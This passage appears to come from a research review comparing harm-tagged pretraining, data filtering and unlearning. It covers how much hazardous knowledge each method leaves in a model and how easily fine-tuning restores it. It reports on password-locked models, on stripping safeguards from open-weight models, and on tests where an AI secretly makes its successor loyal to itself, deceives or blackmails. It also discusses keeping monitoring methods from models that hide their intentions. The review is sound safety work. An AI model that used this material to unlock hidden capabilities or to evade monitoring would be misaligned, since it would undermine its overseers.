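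The unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning and stayed 0.091 ahead. The published figures imply an original gap of about 0.116, so fine-tuning both models closed only about a fifth of it. A tagged model's gain on facts it wasn't fine-tuned on should be corrected in the same way, by fine-tuning both reference models on the same data.

### Twenty times as much text

A developer can also try during pretraining to make flagged content harder to relearn later. In DETER, Glarou and Jaggi removed the 20% of an educational web corpus that a classifier rated most medical. At regular intervals, they trained the model on some of the removed documents with gradient ascent, which made medical text less probable. In the main experiments, they did this once every 50 steps.

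They measured how many tokens from PubMed, a collection of medical papers, each model needed to reach an unfiltered model's loss on other PubMed text. The table gives the results in millions of tokens.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
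| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, recovering the medical knowledge took about 20 times as much fine-tuning with DETER as with document filtering. DETER barely affected the loss on general text, but it did more damage to biology, the closest subject to medicine that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep. Shilov and colleagues' RMU results represented a model that still stored the removed knowledge. The RMU results in this table don't, because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model whose training data had already been filtered to remove medical text.

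The filtered model with a billion parameters caught up after only 100,000 tokens, about as much text as a short novel. It can't have learned the medical facts in a fifth of the corpus from so little text. More likely, it learned the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which lowered its loss enough to match an unfiltered model that had trained on web pages rather than mainly on such papers. A tagged model could also reach this target quickly without any special knowledge of medicine. The test therefore needs to measure answers to factual questions as well as loss on text. Glarou and Jaggi tracked the loss on correct answers to medical questions, and the DETER models remained behind the filtered ones on this measure until the end of the longest runs.

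As in Rathi and Radford's experiments, a high loss before fine-tuning was a poor predictor of how much training a model needed to relearn the content. Glarou and Jaggi trained one 224-million-parameter model in which ordinary training and gradient ascent shared the optimizer's statistics (the running averages of past gradients that shape each step), and another in which each had its own. Medical loss was 25.2 above the unfiltered model's with shared statistics and 8.1 above it with separate ones. Yet the model with shared statistics needed only 2.5 times as many tokens as a filtered model to recover, while the one with separate statistics needed 3.4 times as many. Nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within a few fine-tuning steps.

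Glarou and Jaggi also tried gradient ascent without filtering on a 113-million-parameter model, which trained normally on medical text but periodically took steps to raise its loss on that text. This also made the medical knowledge harder to relearn, but combining filtering with gradient ascent gave a much better trade-off between resistance to relearning and general performance. They suspect that a larger model might have enough capacity to satisfy both objectives, keeping the medical knowledge while suppressing it. The comparison used a single fine-tuning seed.

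A tagged model's only protection against relearning is that some of its knowledge may depend on the tag. The best available evidence on how long this protection lasts comes from the toy models locked from scratch, and a small number of demonstrations was enough to unlock them.

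## How large the gap is

To measure the behaviour-knowledge gap directly, a study would need to pretrain tagged, filtered and unfiltered models on the same corpus, with the same documents flagged, and test what each model knows about those documents. No such study has been found, although one may exist outside the usual preprint collections. Korbak and colleagues had all three kinds of model in 2023 but tested only their output and general ability. Sam and colleagues probed tagged and filtered models, but only for the difference between safe and unsafe text, not for facts. Any estimate of the gap must therefore combine experiments that each lack part of the comparison.

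### Textbooks behind a fixed line

The closest direct measurement of retained knowledge comes from a 2024 textbook experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Each document follows a fixed context, which works like a tag that the model never has to predict. A model with ordinary fine-tuning again stands in for the unfiltered model, and Llama 2 before fine-tuning stands in for the filtered one.

Besides the line announcing a medical textbook and the random string, they tried a soft prompt, ten vectors that they had optimised beforehand to make the textbooks as probable as possible while the model's weights stayed fixed. In the 13-billion-parameter model, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the textbook questions from 59.2% to 65.3%. Retained knowledge comes out as follows:

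| Context in training | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| Random string | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Soft prompt | 1.06 | 1.05 |

All six retention values are close to 1, but they are imprecise because fine-tuning added only six or seven points. If the errors in the scores are independent, each value has a 95% interval of about ±0.25, so most of them are compatible with a true retention of 0.8.

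Zhang and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning shifted the models' predictions on general web text, using the KL divergence between the predictions before and after, which is zero if nothing has changed. For the smaller model, the divergence was 0.082 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.036 with the announcement. For the larger model, it was 0.116 and 0.071. If this shift is used as a proxy for behaviour, retained behaviour is $0.036/0.082 \approx 0.44$ for the smaller model and $0.071/0.116 \approx 0.61$ for the larger, and the gaps are about 0.59 and 0.37.

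Drift includes every change in the predictions, so it is much broader than flagged output. A narrower test, which had the models name a topic after the words "The text is about", suggests a larger gap. With the announcement, the topics' probabilities barely changed even after several passes through the books, though Zhang and colleagues show this only in a chart.

Pretraining might give a different result for several reasons. Llama 2 answered at least 53.5% of the questions before it trained on the textbooks, so it already had medical vocabulary and could recall medical facts. A model pretrained with tags has to learn all of this from scratch, and might be able to use some of it only after the bad tag. The textbook training also lacked the contrast between marked and unmarked text that a harm tag creates. The whole collection had only 25.7 million tokens, and Zhang and colleagues say the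 effect still needs checking with billions of tokens.

### Marking sentences in a model that already knows them

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, use something closer to a harm tag. They continued pretraining instruction-tuned models on 5,000 documents from the WMDP collection on hazardous biology, mixed with Wikipedia text. They put a special token before each sentence whose wording scored above a hazard threshold, which was 40.5% of the sentences in the biology documents. They then fine-tuned the models on 2,000 questions with the hazardous answer after the token, and on 500 of the same questions with a refusal and no token.

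The table gives the share of correct answers on WMDP-Bio.

| Model | Before marking | Token supplied | No token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 79.2% | 80.4% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 69.8% | 70.7% | 17.6% |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 75.8% | 72.9% | 9.9% |

Without the token, the models score below chance because they refuse most questions. Lee and colleagues did not train a filtered model, but the 25% expected from blind guessing can serve as the lower reference point for knowledge, which makes retained knowledge 1.02, 1.02 and 0.94. If behaviour is measured by correct answers in default use, with zero as the lower reference point, retained behaviour is 0.13, 0.25 and 0.13. The gap between retained knowledge and retained behaviour is therefore 0.77 to 0.89.

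These figures show that a token can hide knowledge without destroying it, but not that a model can learn the material from tagged text, because all three models already knew it before the marking began. Lee and colleagues say that marking from the start of pretraining remains untested. Much of the hiding also came from refusal training, which ordinary tagged pretraining doesn't include.

The token unlocked the hazardous knowledge when it came at the start of the answer, as it had in training. When a user typed it into the question instead, the Qwen model refused 88.8% of the time, slightly more often than with no token. A tester who put the token there would have concluded that the model knew almost nothing.

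A low score after the tag is also weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. Lee and colleagues gave an extra round of refusal training to the marked Qwen model and to a comparison model that had only learned to refuse. They then supplied the token and asked questions without answer options. The marked model answered 43.6% correctly and the comparison model 0.5%. Both came from the same original model, which scored 42.7%, so the comparison model had probably kept much of the knowledge but had never learned to connect it with the token.

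### Labels that fail to contain the text

If labels reliably confined what a model learned from the labelled text, a tagged model would be much closer to a filtered one in ordinary use. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested this with false claims by fine-tuning models on invented documents that treated the claims as true. In one version, each document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. When asked, the models easily recognised that the documents were untrustworthy, but training on them still shifted the models' beliefs. Clear signs of falsity weakened the effect only for the most outlandish claims. An instruction to pretend that the claims were true could prevent the shift, but only in chat mode.

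Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a model to rely on a tag by putting each false claim inside one, followed by documents that assumed the claim was true. They also mixed in ordinary instructions with no tag or an empty one, so that the model would stay unchanged when the tag supplied nothing. With ten thousand training claims, the model accepted 86% of new claims placed in the tag, compared with 9% for the original model. But unlike a tag that only marks text as good or bad, this one contains the claim itself, so the model has little need to store it.

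### The evidence in one table

"Empty" means that nobody has measured the quantity. Studies without a tagged model can only help to locate the lower end of the scale.

| Source and models | Tagged? | Measure | Result | Retained behaviour | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues: 124 million parameters | Yes | Average toxicity | 0.0141 unfiltered, 0.0011 tagged | Slightly below 0 | Empty |
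| Maini and colleagues: 1.7 billion | Yes | Attack success rate | 38.8% unfiltered, 43.8% filtered, about 8% tagged | Undefined, since filtering raised the rate | Empty |
| Sam and colleagues: 1.7 billion | Yes | Probes for unsafe text | Tagged model separates best | Empty | Empty (recognition only) |
| Higuchi and colleagues: artificial grammars | Yes | Correct completions without a label | 0.072 after 5 tokens, 0.884 after 10 | Empty | 0.09, then 1.06, with zero as the lower end |
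| Zhang and colleagues: Llama 2 | In fine-tuning | Textbook questions; drift on web text | See above | 0.44 to 0.61, from drift | 0.97 to 1.06 |
| Lee and colleagues: 8 to 14 billion | After pretraining | WMDP-Bio | 71% to 80% with token, 10% to 18% without | 0.13 to 0.25 | 0.94 to 1.02, with guessing as the lower end |
| Greenblatt and colleagues: about 7 billion | Password | Score after a few demonstrations | Most hidden performance returned | Empty | High, but no filtered model |
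| *Deep Ignorance*: 6.9 billion | No | WMDP-Bio, cloze | 36.3% unfiltered, 24.4% to 26.8% filtered | No tagged model | Lower end near chance |
| Chen and colleagues: "medium" size | No | WMDP, multiple choice | 33.7% unfiltered, 30.8% filtered | No tagged model | Lower end well above chance |
| Rathi and Radford: up to 1.8 billion | No | Compute slowdown on medical text | About 30 for documents, over 7,000 for tokens | No tagged model | Lower end depends on the filter |
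| Shilov and colleagues: 254 million | No | Steps to relearn biology | 325 to 350 filtered, 50 after unlearning | No tagged model | Relearning cost empty for tagging |

The best evidence on behaviour comes from Korbak and colleagues, but they report no result for knowledge. In their experiment, tagging cut average toxicity by 92%, from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Retained behaviour was therefore at most $0.0011/0.0141 \approx 0.08$, the value it would take if the filtered model had written no toxic text.

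For knowledge, the values near 1 come from tests that suited the way the model had trained. *Beyond URLs* (2025) gives another reason to expect high retention. It compares kinds of pretraining labels and finds that fine-grained ones speed up learning, while coarse ones make no noticeable difference. A harm tag with two values is about as coarse as a label can be, so it probably has little effect on how much the model learns overall. But that finding concerns general benchmarks, and a tag could still affect one subject more than the rest.

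If retained knowledge is 0.8, a cautious value, and retained behaviour is 0.08, the gap is about 0.7. With full retention of knowledge and no retained behaviour, the gap would be 1. A range of 0.7 to 1 is a reasonable estimate for a tester who has the weights and knows the tag, but it combines results for medical textbook knowledge and toxic behaviour from unrelated models. The table does not rule out a lower value for rare facts in a model tagged from the start. A tester who only asks short questions without a tag might find almost no gap, as with the grammar models, which scored 0.09.

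### A matched experiment

Four pretrained models would fill the empty cells: an unfiltered one, a filtered one, a tagged one, and one with uninformative tags. The uninformative tags are the same tokens in the same positions, but the experimenter chooses good or bad at random for each document. This model would show the effect of the extra tokens alone. The choice has to be made separately for each document because a string that always precedes the same kind of text can come to predict it. In the textbook experiment, the random string always preceded medical text, and after fine-tuning it made medical words more probable, just as the announcement did.

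The filter should remove exactly the documents that get the bad tag, because all four models need the same labels, unlike those of Korbak and colleagues. New unflagged documents can replace the removed ones, so that every model trains on the same number of tokens without repeating text. In both models with tags, a tenth of the documents should be left untagged, because Gao and colleagues found that a model trained only on labelled text did badly without labels. Training each model with three random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

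The experimenter also has to know exactly which facts the filter removed, and can do so by inventing them. The flagged documents could describe imaginary microbes, each with a host, a growth temperature and an essential enzyme drawn at random from long lists. Some facts would appear in one document, some in ten and some in a hundred, in different wordings. The experimenter would insert them after the classifier has run, and only into documents it has flagged. A filtered model could then only guess the answers, because no document the classifier missed would contain the facts and no permitted text would imply them. A second set of invented facts in unflagged documents would show whether tagging harms learning in general.

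Invented facts also make the measurement more precise, because they widen the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models' scores. If the unfiltered model scores 70% on a test of 1,000 four-option questions and the filtered one scores 25%, the standard error of retained knowledge is about 0.04. If the scores were only 2.9 points apart, as in Anthropic's filtering experiment, the same number of questions would give a standard error of about 0.7, too large for the result to be useful.

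Each model would then go through the same tests:

- **Default behaviour.** Ask about the microbes after the good tag, block the bad one, and count how many answers state a planted fact. Behaviour and knowledge then concern the same facts.
- **Prompting.** Repeat the questions with no tag and with the bad tag in its training position, each with zero to five examples.
- **Probing.** Fit a probe on true and false statements about the unflagged facts, and test it on the flagged ones.
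- **Fine-tuning.** Train on half of the flagged facts and test on the other half, with a separate search for the best learning rate for each model.

Because the facts are random, any gain on the untrained half beyond that of the two reference models is elicited knowledge.

A recovered model, made by training the filtered model on the withheld text, would be worth the small amount of extra training. After Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered protein model on the withheld viral sequences, it predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins about as well as their unfiltered model. A recovered language model would know the planted facts but have no experience with tags. If a test can't distinguish it from the filtered model, the test is too weak to support conclusions about tagging. Moderate fine-tuning may not erase the difference between the filtered and unfiltered reference models.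 After both kinds of protein model had trained on measured effects of viral and other mutations, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral proteins was still 0.063 higher.

The experiment should cover several model sizes, such as 100 million, one billion and seven billion parameters. The smallest models may answer at chance even without filtering, so the score should also include the probability of the right answer, which Glarou and Jaggi used for that reason. *Introspective X Training* uses the common estimate of six operations per parameter for each training token. At 20 tokens per parameter, a billion-parameter model therefore needs about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations, which would take about 83 hours on a processor that sustains 400 trillion operations per second. At the hourly price implied by Maiwald and colleagues' figures, twelve such runs would cost about 4,000 dollars, and twelve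 runs at seven billion parameters would cost about 190,000 dollars.

### What the results would mean

The following scores for the tagged model are invented. In every column, the unfiltered model is assumed to score 70 and the filtered model 25. Retained knowledge is in brackets.

| Outcome | No tag | Bad tag | After fine-tuning on other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retention | 68 (0.96) | 70 (1.00) | 70 (1.00) |
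| Partial retention | 45 (0.44) | 47 (0.49) | 48 (0.51) |
| Knowledge confined to the tag | 29 (0.09) | 69 (0.98) | 66 (0.91) |

If the tagged model retained all the flagged facts, it would answer questions about them as well as the unfiltered model does, even without a tag. Only the good tag would keep those facts out of its output, so tagging would offer almost no protection against someone who can change the prompt.

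With partial retention, no test raises the tagged model's score to the unfiltered model's, which suggests that the tagged model stored less. If the model with uninformative tags also scored about 47, the extra tokens would be responsible for the gap, not the label. The experimenter would still need to fine-tune the models on the missing facts to rule out weak elicitation. If the tagged model learned these facts much faster than the filtered one, it had probably stored more than the other tests revealed.

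If the tagged model can use the knowledge only when it sees the bad tag, it will look filtered when asked plain questions and unfiltered when the tag is added. In the table, fine-tuning on other facts removes most of this barrier, but that might not happen. If the score stayed near 29 after fine-tuning, an attacker without the tag would have to teach the model the facts again, and tagging would protect much better than the evidence so far suggests. It would still fail against anyone who found the tag, and a released model's vocabulary normally lists its special tokens.

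## Whether a safe model needs the flagged knowledge

A matched experiment could measure how much flagged knowledge a tagged model retains, but not whether that knowledge makes the model safer. Some researchers argue for keeping flagged text because a model has to know bad conduct to avoid it, while others argue for removing it because a model can't reveal what it never learned. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues argued that objectionable text should stay in the corpus as long as the model learns not to imitate it. They cited earlier work in which less diverse training data made models less robust and amplified social biases.

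### Recognising harm

An assistant must distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones before it can refuse the harmful ones. Whether it needs harmful training text for this seems to depend on the subject. Maini and colleagues' model trained on only the safest documents complied with more harmful requests than the one trained on raw web data, as we would expect if models need harmful text to learn what to refuse. But Rathi and Radford's model with medical tokens removed learned to refuse health questions roughly twice as often as an unfiltered model did. Medicine has its own vocabulary, so a model can learn to refuse any request containing words that were rare in its training data. A request for a threatening letter uses ordinary words, so a model must learn what makes a letter threatening before it can refuse.

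Training on harmful text doesn't produce refusals by itself. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models from ten developers. Their refusal rates on dangerous biology questions ranged from under 10% to almost 100%, and open-weight models tended to refuse less often. Most of these models were presumably trained on broad web text, so differences in safety training probably explain more of the spread than differences in exposure to harmful text.

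Knowing biology doesn't guarantee that a model will recognize a threat either. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a company's report on its own test, finds that leading models missed many threats that the testers had disguised. The models based their refusals on the surface wording of a request, and they also refused a significant share of routine research tasks. A filtered model might miss even more of the disguised threats.

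The argument that a model needs flagged knowledge to recognise harm is stronger, though, for harmful conduct than for hazardous facts. A filtered model that doesn't recognise a disguised request for hazardous virology still lacks most of the facts needed to answer it, but it can write a threatening letter without recognising the threat.

A developer can screen requests with an unfiltered model and answer them with a filtered one, so the model that answers doesn't have to be the one that recognises harm. This works on the developer's own servers, but anyone who downloads the answering model can run it without the screen.

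### Tags as lessons in conduct

*How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, a forum post about the 2023 experiments, makes a broader case for tags. ("P(doom)" is slang for the estimated chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) It argues that filtering leaves bad behaviour outside the training distribution, where it may or may not be hard for the model to extrapolate to. With tags, the model learns the difference between good and bad behaviour during pretraining, and the developer then allows only the good.

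The post proposes separate tags for deceit, criminality, power-seeking and other kinds of conduct. A developer could block the deceit tag and still read the probability the model gave it before the block. If that probability rose, the developer could take it as a warning that the conversation was pushing the model towards deceit, perhaps because of a jailbreak. Safe Beam Search already uses the probability of a warning token in a similar way.

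The post also lists difficulties. Developers would have to name the categories of bad conduct in advance, and each change would mean more pretraining. Skilled attackers can probably fool any classifier, including a tagged model that has learned to act as one. If a system is far more capable than people, it might invent kinds of misconduct that no human text contains. Like Safe Beam Search, these controls work only when the developer runs the model.

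### Stories about treacherous machines

Flagged text might also do harm by shaping a model's predictions about its own behaviour. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, AI safety researcher Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2025) suggests that training on text about treacherous AI could make a model treacherous. Misalignment here means acting against the intentions of the people an AI system is supposed to serve. This worry seems to favour filtering, but Turner also discusses conditional pretraining as a remedy, since labelling such text could keep it in the corpus without letting it shape those predictions.

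A model can know that deception exists without expecting to deceive, and the training text may influence the expectation more than the knowledge. Turner makes this point in reply to the objection that a capable model would work out the idea of deception even if nobody had shown it any, and says the aim is not to hide the idea. According to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, some researchers dismiss the problem, some favour precautions that take little effort, and Turner thinks it is likely to be serious.

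In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. For the filtered model, they used a keyword list to remove most text about AI, which made up 9.3% of the web documents, and repeated other documents to replace it. They trained two more models on the full corpus plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of all tokens. One set of synthetic documents showed AI systems taking the misaligned action when faced with a difficult choice, and the other showed them taking the aligned action, often after considering the alternative.

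Each of the 4,174 test questions offered two possible actions. In one question, an AI system designing its successor can give the successor the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI system's own goals. The questions came from articles and from a textbook on AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the article questions, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind per question, but the researchers wrote none for the textbook questions. The table shows the share of misaligned choices. For the last column, the models had gone through the same assistant training and were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless.

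| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions, as assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, with misaligned examples | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Unfiltered, with aligned examples | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Filtered, with aligned examples | 4% | 4% | 7% |

Filtering lowered the rate on the article questions from 45% to 31%, while adding good examples to the unfiltered corpus lowered it to 9%. The retained behaviour of the model with good examples would be $(9-31)/(45-31) \approx -1.6$. So a model can train on all the flagged text and still choose better than a filtered one. None of these models had good and bad tags, so the result supports keeping the text and adding good examples, but it doesn't show that tags would have the same effect.

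Some of the 14 points may come from the test format. The unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to pick an answer by its position, and a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%, because each score is an average over both orders of the options. The filter also removed ordinary technical text about language models along with the stories of evil robots, so the experiment can't show which removal mattered.

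The results are mixed on whether filtered models are unpredictable on unfamiliar subjects. On a separate personality test, the filtered model's answers were closer to random than the unfiltered model's, and it scored higher on traits such as psychopathy. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave. On the main questions, though, the filtered model was further than the unfiltered one from the 50% that random answers would give, and its average varied slightly less across eight versions of the prompt.

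Surprisingly, the model in the row for misaligned examples was the worst of the five before assistant training, but afterwards it made fewer misaligned choices than the filtered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to train away, as Li and colleagues found when they steered models pretrained on 4chan text away from toxicity. But when the misaligned examples came only in midtraining, the rate of misaligned choices after assistant training was 42%. Each model is a single training run, so chance could explain part of this difference.

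A smaller experiment is closer to tagging. The researchers introduced a new token as the name of a virtuous character and added 28,872 stories about the character to midtraining. When the prompt identified the model as this character, it made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model, though many more than a model trained on the synthetic documents. The model with the stories had also trained on filtered data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the token's effect.

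Tice and colleagues conclude that developers may gain more from good examples than from trying to remove every bad one. They would still consider filtering out detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, because these could help the model infer when someone is watching. They also think developers may need to filter out especially harmful examples of conduct that no later training targets.

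### How far the lesson carries

The questions in that experiment closely resembled the synthetic documents. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported results on more realistic tests. OpenAI trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models, on 230,000 of the aligned documents and another copy on 230,000 of the misaligned ones, about 340 million tokens each. A third copy received neither set. OpenAI then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, but left out safety training, which could have obscured the effect of the documents.

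The three models ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, but with smaller differences. The models trained on aligned and misaligned documents mostly scored alike in seven tests of chat behaviour, including deception and blackmail. The aligned documents gave better results on the blackmail test, while the misaligned documents gave better results on a test of concern for human well-being. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly in tests where the model acts as an agent, such as coding problems that it can solve only by cheating.

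Both kinds of document gave chat scores at least as good as no documents. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment failures, whatever the ending, may make the failures more salient to the model, so that later training corrects them more efficiently. If that is right, it favours keeping flagged content, because the benefit would come from knowing about the failures rather than from a flattering picture of AI. The good examples would also probably have less effect than the drop from 45% to 9% suggests.

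OpenAI calls the results preliminary and notes that 340 million tokens may be too few, or that the documents may work better earlier in training. The models may also have behaved well because they recognised the tests. No copy was trained on a filtered corpus, so the study shows how adding text affects behaviour, but the effect of removing text at this scale remains untested.

### When other people hold the weights

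Removing flagged content is easiest to justify for open-weight models. In an interview, Steph Guerra of RAND, an American research organisation, said that several such models tested by her team had capabilities comparable to those of leading models in general, and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for people who work on policy, explains that refusal training changes a model's behaviour but leaves its knowledge in the weights. Tagging also leaves the knowledge there. Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models needed only a few demonstrations to perform well without their password.

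Fine-tuning can teach a filtered model as well. Maiwald and colleagues restored a protein model for less than 80 dollars, though the filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance* still lagged behind after 10,000 steps. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, another forum post, argues that AI agents will increasingly do the engineering for an attacker, so resistance to tampering will depend mainly on how much an attack costs. This weakens both methods, though filtering less. An attacker may need only a few examples to bring out what a tagged model already knows, but for a filtered model an agent would also have to find or write text that contains the missing facts.

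A successful attack on a model yields only information, which Guerra calls one small step on a long path that also requires materials, laboratory work and a means of release. She recommends several layers of defence, including checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and points out that safeguards on closed models can fail too. A filter can be useful as one of these layers even if it can be broken.

Removal does much less to stop an attacker when the flagged content is harmful conduct. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on narrow sets of bad medical, financial or sporting advice. All four became broadly misaligned, whatever their pretraining data, and none was consistently more resistant than the rest. Fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of harmless questions and code left their rates of misaligned choices roughly unchanged. An attacker can therefore make an abusive model from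 a filtered one, because abuse requires few facts. For everyone else, a model that learned to recognise abuse may be safer.

### Facts that a search can supply

Removing a fact also achieves little if the model can look it up in an encyclopedia with a search tool, since the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use a passage in the prompt almost as well as the unfiltered one. Removal helps more when the facts are scattered across many specialist papers, because a model that knows them all saves an attacker the work of collecting and combining them.

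A developer who keeps the weights has more options. Guerra favours managed access, in which legitimate researchers can use powerful tools that others can't. With a tagged model, the developer could provide this by letting only approved users generate text after the bad tag. A filtered model could serve the same users by reading from a restricted collection of documents. The tagged model would probably draw on broader knowledge of the subject, but a successful jailbreak or theft of the weights would expose that knowledge to unapproved users.

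Some safety measures depend on the model not knowing certain things, no matter who holds the weights. If a developer wants to catch a model that hides its intentions, the model shouldn't know how the monitoring works. Tagging suits this purpose badly because, although a good tag influences what kind of text the model writes, conditional training doesn't stop the model from using what it learned under the bad tag to decide what to write. Filtering can keep details of the monitoring out of the weights, although a model could still infer from much of what people write about AI that someone monitors it. The particular method is harder to guess, and the developer can keep it off the public web and out of the documents the model can search.
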